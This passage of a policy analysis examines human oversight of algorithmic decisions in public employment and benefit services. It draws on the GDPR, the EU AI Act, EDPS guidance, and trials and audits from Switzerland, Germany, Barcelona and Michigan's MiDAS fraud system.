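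Lawmakers could also change the rules that decided the case. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but the Austrian data protection authority expects negotiations to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). In Austria, a government bill would allow public authorities to issue fully automated decisions. epicenter.works (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the bill, says the bill doesn't require a human to make the final decision and isn't limited to simple mass procedures, a limit the Economic Chamber had suggested. The bill concerns official decisions, so it would probably matter more for unemployment benefit than for sorting jobseekers into support groups.

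### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR applies regardless of the technique a service uses. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover the Polish formula. A regression like AMAS is a borderline case. Kopf said that one would probably use AI for the task today, and the Act would cover such a successor.

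The Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, and an annex lists the uses that count. Two entries matter most to employment services:

- **Public benefits and services.** This entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's preamble mentions support after loss of employment, so a model that assesses claims for unemployment benefit clearly belongs here. Profiling for support groups is less certain. The argument for including it is stronger where a group closes off certain help, as AMAS's low group would have done.
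- **Recruitment and selection.** This entry includes filtering applications, evaluating candidates and placing targeted job advertisements. A matching tool that ranks jobseekers for an employer fits it well. A tool that only suggests vacancies to the jobseeker is harder to place.

A chatbot that explains reporting duties would normally fit neither entry, even though Irena lost some days of benefit because one gave her a wrong answer. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with examples of uses that are and aren't high-risk, and the Commission should use them to settle whether profiling people for support groups is high-risk.

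Under the AI Act, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS did so. A profiling system with a listed use therefore stays high-risk even if caseworkers make the decisions, and the service must make sure that someone oversees it properly. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to the system if a caseworker really decides.

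Article 14 sets design requirements that the system's provider must meet. A service that has a model developed and uses it under its own name is both provider and user. The design must allow the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. It must also allow them to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

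Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make a decision about them.

These duties apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027, after lawmakers postponed the original date of August 2026. As passed in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

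Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, and Article 26 lets the organisation decide how to use its own resources. On paper, a service could comply by training its caseworkers and telling them they may disagree with the system, even if they are overworked.

### Turning the duties into conditions of appointment

In September 2025 the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, published a paper on human oversight that gives more detail on what such a person needs. The paper expressly excludes legal interpretation, so a service can't treat it as a definition of "necessary support", but it is still useful for writing a reviewer's terms of appointment.

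The first of these terms is enough time, and the amount depends on the decision. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking a rule. In an employment office, a reviewer can check a date in the file quickly but needs much longer to decide whether a training course would help someone.

Workload matters because it usually takes longer to change an output than to accept it. Suppose a reviewer has $T$ minutes for $N$ outputs, and needs $a$ minutes to accept one and $d$ minutes to change one. The largest number she can change is

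$$k_{\max} = \frac{T - Na}{d - a}.$$

In an invented example, a reviewer has two hours to check 40 outputs, and she needs two minutes to accept one or 12 minutes to change one. She can change at most four, so her override rate can't exceed 10%. If six of the 40 are wrong, at least two will stand, even if she recognises all six. With 50 outputs she can change only two, and with 60 she can't change any, although her formal authority remains the same.

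A service should therefore set the caseload by how many outputs it expects reviewers to change. If it expects 15% of outputs to be wrong, the reviewer in this example needs 140 minutes rather than 120 to review 40 outputs. The service could instead reduce the time each change takes, for example by asking for less written justification.

Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system, particularly if it later turns out to have been right. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited changes to the system's outputs. A service can write into the appointment that nobody will judge the reviewer by how many outputs she changes or cases she closes. It can instead check a random sample of her work, including outputs she accepted, so that accepting everything isn't the safe choice.

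The reviewer also needs some protection when she accepts an output. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. A Swedish reviewer who couldn't see that someone's 450 benefit days had run out should not be held responsible for the wrongful sanction. The appointment should therefore list the records the reviewer can open and the errors she can't be expected to find.

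Training is harder to specify, because neither experience nor explanations reliably protect against automation bias. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients, and they made worse choices when given incorrect recommendations with simple explanations. Neither experiment tested caseworkers, but the second suggests caution about the explanations that AMS planned to show. Training could include past cases in which the model was wrong but its explanation sounded sensible, so that caseworkers practise rejecting it.

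The reviewer's incentives also matter. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. In an employment service that rewards offices for placements, a caseworker may likewise put placement figures above fairness when deciding who gets a training course. She might overrule the model often and still leave the people who need most help without it. A service could reduce this risk by appointing reviewers whose pay and assessment don't depend on placement figures.

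### Could the caseworker decide otherwise, and does she?

The 2025 ruling is mainly about whether an AMS caseworker could have departed from the score. The data protection authority was also worried about whether she would have done so, and cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The two questions need different evidence, and either could reasonably come first.

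A service has to know whether a system is lawful before introducing it, when there is no staff behaviour to examine. A court can examine the instructions, software and training at that stage. A system's legality also should not depend on a minimum override rate. If a model is right 95% of the time, a careful caseworker will agree with it about 95% of the time. A minimum would push her to change correct results, and could make an accurate tool illegal because staff usually agree with it.

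On the other hand, the Court of Justice itself relied on behaviour. Its account doesn't suggest that the bank had to follow SCHUFA's score, only that it nearly always refused a loan when the score was too low. If freedom to decide otherwise were enough, the score would not have counted as a decision. The GDPR also requires organisations that process personal data to prove that they do so lawfully. One can therefore object that AMS should have had to show that its caseworkers would use their freedom, instead of benefiting from a lack of signs that they wouldn't. The EDPS goes further and recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

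The objection is persuasive for a system that has been running for some time, but less so for one that a regulator stopped before it was introduced. It seems reasonable to let a service start if it has good arrangements, and then require it to collect evidence on what caseworkers do. Neither the Court of Justice nor the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set a percentage at which a score becomes decisive, so a service also has to choose what to measure.

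The SCHUFA judgment suggests measuring how often a low score leads to a bad result. Suppose a model puts 200 of 1,000 jobseekers in the low group, and caseworkers move 50 of the 1,000 to a different group, an override rate of 5%. If all 50 were in the low group, caseworkers rejected a quarter of the low scores. If all 50 had medium or high scores, every low score stood, much as nearly every low credit score in SCHUFA led to a refusal.

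A service could check whether caseworkers left the low scores in place because they agreed with them, using a variant of the blind test that needs no second caseworker. Each caseworker would choose a group after the interview and see the score only afterwards. Suppose a caseworker's first choice differs from the model's in 25 of 100 interviews, and she switches to the model's group in 20 of those. The override rate is again 5%, but she switched in 80% of the disagreements. If her first choice had differed in only five interviews and she had kept it each time, the override rate would still be 5%, but she would never have switched.

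Some of those 20 switches may have been sensible, because the model draws on the records of far more jobseekers than any caseworker has met. But the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the score influences the decision, whether or not the decision improves.

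## Trials of whether caseworkers improve on a model's advice

Switching to a model's recommendation can make a caseworker's decision better or worse. To find out which happens more often, researchers need to know what caseworkers decide with and without the advice, and which decisions turn out to be right. Most studies of employment services collect only some of this information.

### A Swiss trial in which the advice changed almost nothing

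*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) has the strongest design of these studies, though it is old. It evaluated a statistical system that advised Swiss caseworkers on which labour market programme to choose for each jobseeker. The system predicted the jobseeker's outcome under each programme they could join and suggested the one with the best prediction. In the several employment offices that piloted it, a random half of the caseworkers used the system and the other half served as a comparison group. All of them remained free to choose any programme.

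*Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, by the research network J-PAL, gives the main results for a sample of 35,390 jobseekers. Both caseworkers with the system and those without it assigned 29% of jobseekers to one of the programmes that the system predicted to be significantly best for them. Only 12% of jobseekers got the programme at the top of the system's list.

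Caseworkers would have chosen the recommended programmes in nearly three cases out of ten even without the advice. If there had been no random comparison group, the pilot offices might have concluded that caseworkers were taking the advice in those cases. A high agreement rate is therefore as ambiguous as a low override rate, and the comparison group resolves the ambiguity at little cost.

For nearly two thirds of jobseekers, the caseworker never analysed the prediction report, so the advice could have made a difference only for the remaining third or so. The two figures of 29% are rounded and could differ by up to one percentage point. If that whole difference came from the third whose reports were analysed, then, leaving chance aside, analysing a report raised the share of jobseekers in a recommended programme by about three points at most. Even the caseworkers who looked at the advice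 seem to have made little use of it.

According to J-PAL, the researchers think caseworkers either trusted their own judgement more or feared that an outside tool would later restrict their autonomy. Effort may also have mattered. In Poland, the program's profile stood unless a caseworker typed a justification for changing it, while in Switzerland a recommendation had no effect unless a caseworker read the report and acted on it. Staff in both countries mostly did what took less effort, which would explain why Polish caseworkers accepted nearly every profile and Swiss caseworkers ignored nearly every recommendation. A service could test this by making the recommended programme the default choice for a random half of its caseworkers.

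J-PAL concludes that leaving the choice to caseworkers may limit what such systems can achieve. That is true only if the recommendations were good, which the trial couldn't establish. Both groups of jobseekers got recommended programmes equally often, so comparing their later employment wouldn't show whether those programmes worked better. Predicting a programme's effect is also harder than predicting who will find work, because past records show only what happened after the programme each person took, not what would have happened after another. A current model might give better advice than this older system, but that wouldn't have helped jobseekers whose caseworkers didn't read the advice.

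### What a reviewer must know that the model doesn't

Predictions about who will find work are easier to check, and models have a good record of making them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies, from 2014 and 2015, in which statistical models predicted long-term unemployment much better than people did. Both studies are more than ten years old, but newer models are unlikely to compare less well with caseworkers.

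A caseworker who predicts less accurately than the model can still improve on its advice if she overrules it in the right cases.

Suppose a service has to decide which of 100 jobseekers need extra help, and a model classifies 80 of them correctly. (Kern and colleagues say developers reported the same accuracy for the Austrian model.) Each jobseeker either needs extra help or doesn't, so changing a wrong output always makes it right. The table compares four invented reviewers. On her own, the second reviewer would be right 65% of the time, both in cases the model gets right and in cases it gets wrong.

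| What the reviewer does | Good advice rejected (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0% |
| Ignores the advice and decides alone | 28 | 7 | 65 | 41% |
| Changes ten outputs at random | 8 | 18 | 74 | 10% |
| Changes ten outputs because of a fact the model lacks | 2 | 12 | 86 | 10% |

The reviewer who ignores the advice catches the most errors, 13 of 20, but makes the worst decisions because she also discards 28 correct outputs. A service that measured only her catch rate would rate her its best reviewer. Of the two reviewers with an override rate of 10%, one makes 12 more correct decisions than the other, although a log of their changes would look the same.

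With the symbols from the formula for the override rate, where $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes, review improves accuracy when

$$ec > (1-e)f, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

To improve on the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, and more than 19 times as likely if the model is right 95% of the time. Reviewers who intervene on a hunch therefore do more harm as models get better.

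The fourth reviewer intervenes only when she knows something relevant. In the example, she learns a fact about ten jobseekers that isn't in the model's data, and the model is wrong about eight of them. Such a fact justifies overruling the model only if the model is wrong about more than half of the people for whom the fact is true. A fact that raises the chance of an error from 20% to 40% is a good reason to ask another question, but the model's answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

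The test changes if one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly refusing help does three times as much damage as wrongly giving it, the reviewer should grant help against the model's advice when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds 25%.

A caseworker adds nothing to the model's advice by reusing facts that the model has already taken into account. The Austrian model included age, so a caseworker who marks Irena down for being 56 counts her age twice. The caseworker would add something if she checked the original CV and saw that Irena has no bookkeeping qualification, because the model had used a record that wrongly listed one. She could also add something by considering homelessness, which neither the Polish questionnaire nor the Austrian model took into account. In each case she has to find the fact, and she usually can't do that from the score alone.

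Testing whether review is worthwhile therefore requires comparing the model alone with the model plus a caseworker who may overrule it. The older comparisons that Kern and colleagues cite can't settle the question because they compare caseworkers with a model.

A reviewer's corrections can benefit one group of jobseekers more than another without changing her total accuracy. This can happen through selective adherence, which means following a model's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong outputs concern jobseekers of foreign origin, and the fourth reviewer corrects one of those and seven of the other ten. She still gets 86 decisions right, but her catch rate is 10% for one group and 70% for the other. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed an unfair system as readily as a fair one. This gives some reason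 to worry, although the professionals weren't public officials and caseworkers may behave differently. A service can check for this problem by calculating the catch rate for each group.

### Which advice caseworkers notice

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied verbatim transcripts of discussions in which child welfare workers decided whether the authorities should intervene in a family. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. The transcripts are good evidence for this because they record what staff said while deciding, not what they remembered later.

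It makes some sense for a caseworker to ignore a middling score, which adds little to what she already knows. In an employment service, however, the score may still determine the jobseeker's group. The Flemish service puts someone with a 34% chance of finding work in the red group and someone with a 36% chance in the next one up. If a caseworker disregards both scores but leaves the groups as they are, nobody has considered whether the two people need different help. With extreme scores, the risk is that a caseworker follows one produced by a false entry in the record, because it looks like the model's most confident advice.

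Interviews give a more reassuring picture of how officials use such tools. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* found that public officials most often combined the tool with their own judgement, while some avoided it and few deferred to it. This fits the Swiss trial better than the evidence from Poland, where many caseworkers left apparent mistakes uncorrected. But interviews probably understate deference, because officials who have stopped checking the tool's advice may not realise they have.

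In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked Danish caseworkers what they would want AI to do. The researchers held a workshop with around 35 caseworkers from different public services in autumn 2019, then interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers thought AI would be valuable when it strengthened their position. They could use it to argue to management that a case needed extra resources, or to support their choice of a particular programme when dealing with a jobseeker.

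This wish is understandable but has little to do with checking. A caseworker who uses a score to win an argument will bring it up when it supports her view and may not mention it when it doesn't. She would then be least likely to use the advice when it could correct her. A service that wants both uses could again have caseworkers decide for themselves before they see the score.

When Flügge and colleagues did their research, the Danish authorities had already built a model to predict long-term unemployment. The researchers observed that caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions, and that neither caseworkers nor jobseekers could see what the predictions were for. A caseworker can't work out from a figure such as "70% risk" which fact to check or which programme to offer. The researchers also stress that casework is less solitary than it appears in the computer record. It depends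 on notes from colleagues, doctors and unions, and in an earlier study they describe, caseworkers who got stuck on a hard case asked their colleagues. Those colleagues may know a fact that the model lacks, so an experiment in which each caseworker reviews a score alone could underestimate how well an office can correct the model's errors.

### An AI aid for career counselling in Germany

A newer kind of system assists counsellors during their conversations with clients. *Evaluationsbericht zur Einbindung von KI in die Berufsberatung* (Fischer, 2026) evaluated a prototype that the German Federal Employment Agency's university developed with AI researchers. The prototype transcribes the conversation, picks out criteria such as the client's school-leaving qualification or interests, and suggests occupations from the official database BERUFENET. The counsellor can also ask a chatbot called Nova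 how to continue the conversation. In the tests, the program also simulated the clients.

The evaluation drew on focus groups with 43 people and a survey of 97, including 41 students and 26 practising counsellors. Of those surveyed, 93% agreed that the AI could provide useful prompts for a counselling session and 77% could imagine using something like it, but 92% saw areas that needed improvement. These results don't show whether the prototype leads to better advice, because they are opinions and 59 of the 97 respondents had only watched a demonstration.

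The focus groups are more informative, because participants described some errors that were obvious and others that were hard to spot. The program suggested five graduate occupations for someone with no prospect of getting the school qualification they require, which any counsellor would notice. In another session, Nova's output described a client as insecure after 23 sentences, which is much harder to check and could influence everything the counsellor asked next. Counsellors who relied on the tool to translate were least able to catch errors, because they had no other way of knowing what the client had said.

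The aid also changed how counsellors thought before there was a result to review. One said that counsellors automatically think of medical assistant or nurse for a pupil who is interested in biology and finishing an intermediate school certificate. The program also showed occupations that require a degree, which made him consider advising the pupil to stay at school. For another participant, the options narrowed too early. Her simulated client needed to explore many interests, but she said the search for matching occupations made the session like a detective game.

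If the program has shaped the interview, a counsellor who reads the notes afterwards can't give an independent opinion, so a blind second decision would need a second interview without the program.

The prototype already included a review step. When it detected an answer in the conversation, it highlighted a suggestion, which the counsellor had to confirm before it entered the client's record. Some participants found this too complicated and wanted the information to appear automatically, which is reasonable when a session may last only 20 minutes. But the same step could have stopped Irena's false bookkeeping qualification before any later tool used it. Fischer recognises this conflict and leaves open how to resolve it. One compromise would be to fill in most fields automatically and ask counsellors to confirm only those that can change a client's options, such as qualifications.

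Participants also asked the developers to mark which text came unchanged from BERUFENET and which the AI had written. These labels would help reviewers more than a general warning to be critical, because they could spend their limited time checking the AI's text.

Fischer asks whether trainees can judge the AI's suggestions before they have counselling experience. A trial could test this by inserting known errors into simulated sessions and comparing how many of the errors trainees and experienced counsellors detect. The prototype would suit such a trial because its clients are invented, so nobody would get bad advice.

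### Shortlisting in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The vendor hasn't disclosed how the platform matches and ranks people, so it isn't known how much of it is AI.

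In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records run from September 2017 to September 2022, so they don't show how the platform works today. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain, but the stages between registration and hiring looked less equal.

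| Stage | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: average minimum salary of the vacancy | €16,492 | €17,639 |
| Shortlisting rate, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% |
| Shortlisting rate, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% |
| Shortlisting rate, jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% |

The salary gap at the matching stage persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in lower-paid sectors doesn't fully explain it. Between matching and shortlisting, women's share of candidates fell significantly in four sectors. The largest fall was in real estate and architecture, from 27.0% to 14.6%. In healthcare, where women were 70.7% of the matched candidates, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

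Galdón-Clavell makes clear that the records can't establish that the platform caused the first gap and the analysts caused the second. Analysts choose keywords that influence whom the platform finds, and its ranking influences whom they read first. The records also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, which could account for some of the differences, and 24% of the records don't give the candidate's gender.

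The audit established that disparities remained in a process where a person chose every shortlist. The analysts may have created these disparities, passed them on or reduced them. Nobody can determine which, because Barcelona Activa kept no record of the keywords, the filters (which included sex and age) or the reasons for leaving someone out.

The service also kept no record of the people a search left out. The data contain no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. There may be a harmless explanation, such as someone having cut older people from the data set. But if the search filters removed them, an analyst who carefully read every profile on the list would never have seen a 56-year-old like Irena.

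Barcelona Activa could separate the two influences by saving the list that each search returns and giving a second analyst some of the lists with the candidates in random order. If the second analyst picks different people, and both analysts tend to choose from the top of their own list, the platform's ranking is influencing their choices. If women's share falls by the same amount whatever the order, the cause is the analysts' judgement or the candidates' qualifications.

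### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and argues that the policies themselves are the problem. By oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. Most research, he argues, suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. Lawmakers who worry about errors, bias and rigid decisions nevertheless allow an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, so the requirement removes their objection even if that person can't prevent the harm. The agency and the vendor can then blame the front-line worker.

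The employment-service evidence supports the first step, though not quite in the expected form. Swiss caseworkers didn't defer to the system, and deference was rare in Snow's interviews. But this doesn't make their oversight effective, because a caseworker who never opens the report isn't overseeing anything. If the model is good, she also makes worse decisions than one who accepts all its advice. Whether caseworkers ignore the model or defer to it affects which training would help. Training against automation bias would have been useless in the Swiss offices, and training to trust the model would have been harmful in Poland, where the formula was poor.

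Caseworkers who review individual cases cannot change some of the most important choices, such as which group gets the most help. Kern and colleagues give an example from Austria, where the model predicted lower short-term job prospects for women. Women would be more likely than men to receive help if it were concentrated on people with low prospects, but could be less likely to receive it if the policy favoured the medium group, as AMS, the Austrian public employment service, intended. Correcting a few scores does not change that policy, yet caseworkers' freedom to correct them was central to the ruling in AMS's favour.

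Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, it justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable. The agency would have to show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy, even with a person overseeing it. The justification would need public review and approval before the agency could start. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide without oversight.

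One objection to Green's procedure is that it puts the whole burden of proof on the new system. Caseworkers without a model also make mistakes, and no one had to prove their accuracy before they began. If the evidence is inconclusive, the agency has to keep the old method even where it is probably worse. Green partly answers this by requiring the written justification only for high-stakes decisions. The delay seems worth it for a model that closes off training courses, but for a tool that suggests vacancies, the procedure would probably cause more trouble than it prevented.

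An agency also can't observe how its staff use a system until they start using it. AMS was in this position when the data protection authority stopped it. A laboratory test helps only a little, since participants don't have hundreds of clients waiting or a manager who counts placements. Following the Swiss design, a regulator could permit a trial that gives the system to a random half of caseworkers in a few offices, and withhold approval for the rest of the country until the results are in.

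Such a trial should compare three sets of decisions: those of caseworkers without the model, those of caseworkers with it, and those the model would have made alone, which the service can calculate without acting on them. Checking these decisions against later employment can mislead. If the model predicts that someone will stay unemployed, and she then finds work thanks to a course, a correct warning looks like an error. To avoid this, the service would have to compare people who got similar help, or assign some of the help at random.

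One successful trial wouldn't be enough. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while both rates fell by about half. The auditor found no record of a deliberate change that would explain these changes. A test in either year would have been misleading about the other, and staff habits can shift similarly after a pilot ends. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits.

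If a trial found that the model alone was more accurate than caseworkers using it, the service could no longer defend their review as quality control. It might still want a person involved so that jobseekers can explain why their records are wrong. Caseworkers would need to hear from jobseekers to do this, but the service could reasonably stop asking them to reconsider every score.

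## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the US rule that civil servants decide

Much more depends on an accusation of fraud than on the low-stakes scores that caseworkers may waste time reconsidering. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system accuse claimants of fraud with no person checking. When the state later reviewed some of the findings, 93% of those were wrong. Since 1940, US federal law has required states to hire unemployment insurance staff on merit, and the federal Department of Labor interprets that law to mean that only those staff may make fraud findings.

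Private vendors built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for $47 million. The law review article *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) counts it as part of the first wave of AI in benefits administration, but the agency's own description suggests it used fixed rules, not a learned model. The case is still relevant to AI because a model that flags a suspicious claim also doesn't establish whether the claimant did anything wrong.

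### From a data mismatch to a fraud penalty

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described the process in its response to an audit. When the agency received conflicting information about a fact that mattered to a claim, MiDAS could stop payment and open an issue on the claim that established an overpayment and, if applicable, a fraud penalty. It also sent the claimant a questionnaire meant to resolve the conflict and show whether she had deliberately misled the agency. Accused claimants faced stiff penalties, and the state seized millions of dollars in wages and tax refunds to collect what it thought it was owed.

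Conflicting information can have an innocent cause. Suppose a claimant earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other seven. She correctly reports no earnings for those seven weeks, and her employer correctly reports $6,000 for the quarter. If a program spreads the $6,000 evenly over 13 weeks, she appears to have hidden about $462 in every week she claimed. Anyone could clear this up quickly by asking for the date of her last working day.

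A questionnaire can serve the same purpose if it reaches the claimant and she remembers the facts. But someone who has found work may no longer be watching for letters from the agency. According to Government Technology, MiDAS also decided cases dating back to 2007, so some people had to account for earnings from six or more years earlier.

### What the 93% refers to

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system was wrong in 93% of them. Michigan Public's later report, *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017), states that more than 20,000 people were wrongly accused. If each person had one case, the review covered about 21,500 cases, or 40% of those flagged.

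The roughly 20,000 false accusations seem to be cases that no person had checked. Government Technology attributes them to the period when MiDAS ran without human backup, and adds that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 further findings in which people were involved to some degree. The error rate among those findings was lower but still significant.

Ho and colleagues apply the 93% error rate to all the nearly 40,000 people accused. That would mean about 37,000 false accusations, many more than the agency had acknowledged when it reported the rate. A safer claim is that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people and that at least half of the accusations were false.

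Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a short trade report, gives a similar error rate of 92%, but bases it on appeals, only 8% of which ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the error rate among the rest could easily have been lower. According to the report, the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. Appeals therefore couldn't make up for the missing review.

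A claimant wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, in which case she owed the money back but no penalty.

In 2015, the agency again began requiring employees to review fraud findings before issuing them. A Guardian article quoted by Boing Boing (2016) says this happened in the run-up to a scathing report by the state's auditor general. Almost any review would have helped, because 93% of the unchecked findings were wrong.

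The lower error rate among findings with some human involvement suggests that staff caught some errors, although the agency may have given them different kinds of cases. The rate was still significant, so having a person somewhere in the process wasn't enough to prevent errors.

### Who answered for the system in court

Claimants and the state spent nearly a decade in litigation. In 2017 the state settled a federal case and, as Bridge Michigan reports, agreed to extensive reforms of the system. In another case, state officials argued that MiDAS, not they, had violated the claimants' rights. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2019 because state employees had implemented the system, overseen it and enforced its false findings.

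In 2021 a district court refused to dismiss the claims against the contractors before trial, finding that the state had relied heavily on their expertise. The contractors had designed the system, trained state employees to use it and monitored how it performed.

In October 2022 the state announced a $20 million settlement for more than 8,000 claimants, an average of less than $2,500 each. The contractors paid $180,000 in a federal settlement, about 0.4% of what the system had cost. Ho and colleagues doubt that Michigan intended to take money from innocent people, but settlements this small give a vendor little financial reason to find out whether its system does so.

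### Why the law requires staff hired on merit

In the US, the federal government pays most of the cost of administering unemployment insurance, and the states run it. The Social Security Act of 1935 let states choose their staff as they liked. Reports soon followed that benefits were arriving weeks late and jobs were going to political supporters. In January 1939 President Roosevelt told Congress that "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" had done harm in some states. Later that year Congress made federal funding conditional, from 1940, on "personnel standards on a merit basis". Few states had a general civil service then, and in 1936 only four had required unemployment insurance appointments to follow civil service rules.

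Merit staffing means that a state hires and promotes people for their ability and protects them from pressure to serve a political party. One purpose was to ensure that staff were competent, which is still difficult in this work. Assessing a claim can involve 3,600 separate requirements, and one employee of California's agency called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. The other purpose was to keep politicians from replacing staff after each election or influencing who receives benefits.

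The rule had been in force for more than 70 years when Michigan switched MiDAS on, but it didn't prevent the false findings, perhaps partly because the federal government has no practical way to enforce it. The government can ask a state for a plan to correct its failings or withhold all of the state's administrative funding, which would also hurt claimants. Ho and colleagues believe it has never withheld the funding.

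### What only a merit-staffed employee may do

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (January 2021) lists the tasks that states could and could not give to contractors once an emergency exemption for the pandemic expired.

| Reserved for merit-staffed employees | Open to contractors |
|---|---|
| Advising a claimant about her eligibility in her own circumstances | Giving general information, or the status of her claim |
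| Analysing facts in order to decide eligibility | Writing down answers to a set list of questions |
| Deciding eligibility | Noting that a claimant missed an appointment or didn't reply |
| Directly supervising people who do any of these tasks | Programming and maintaining the computer system |

The left-hand column also applies to decisions about employers' tax. The department also ruled that findings of overpayment or fraud "may not be made using automated systems". A merit-staffed employee has to make them.

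Under these rules, a contractor could have noted that a Michigan claimant didn't return her questionnaire, but an employee would have had to decide what to do about it. If state law permits, the state may deny benefits from the date she failed to respond, which is a much milder consequence than a finding of fraud.

The lists also cover chatbots, at least implicitly. In the US, answering Irena's question about her monthly report would probably count as giving advice about her own circumstances, so the chatbot would have had to pass the question to an employee.

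The last row of the table is harder to defend, because it lets contractors write the program that sorts thousands of claims even though they are not allowed to decide claims themselves. The department requires state agencies to give contractors detailed instructions and to leave final approval of any discretionary decision to merit-staffed employees. This protects claimants only if someone at the agency understands the program well enough to notice when it makes a discretionary decision.

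### When the facts lead to only one conclusion

An older federal text, the department's 2012 handbook, which Ho and colleagues quote, is more permissive. It acknowledges that some states let a system decide certain limited issues, often whether the claimant was available for work or looked for it, from her answers alone. The handbook allows this on the condition that the "facts must lead to only one conclusion on the issue". Otherwise, an adjudicator, the employee who decides claims, must intervene.

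This invented claim passes the test. A state pays benefit only for weeks in which the claimant was available for work. A woman reports on her weekly form that she wasn't available on any day because she was on holiday abroad, and she confirms her answer when the system shows it to her again. If state law has no exception for holidays, no adjudicator could pay her for that week, so a program can safely reach the same result.

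In a disputed claim, a man whose state requires three job-search activities a week lists two applications and a CV-writing workshop at his local library. State rules accept workshops run by the state's job centres "or a similar organisation". Two adjudicators could disagree about whether a library is similar enough, so the decision requires an adjudicator's judgement.

The form's design affects whether the man's claim reaches an adjudicator. If the form has a box for describing each activity, the word "library" may prompt the system to refer the claim. If it only asks "Did you complete three qualifying activities?", he may cautiously answer no. The recorded facts then lead to only one conclusion, and the system denies his claim. Narrower questions therefore make more cases look clear. Similarly, the Polish questionnaire didn't let a homeless man give homelessness as an obstacle to work.

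A case record can also have every field on the form filled in and still lack the fact that matters. In the unlawful Swedish sanctions, the missed deadline seemed to allow only one conclusion until IAF checked how many benefit days the person had used.

To apply the test properly, a state would have to check whether its staff agree with the system about which cases are clear. It could have several adjudicators re-decide the same sample of automated cases without seeing the original decisions. If they disagree about a type of case, the system shouldn't decide it alone. The state would also have to phone some of the claimants, since adjudicators who read the same incomplete form may all agree on the wrong answer. An AI model that reads free-text answers could pick out cases like the library workshop, but the state would then need to check a sample of the cases the model classified as clear.

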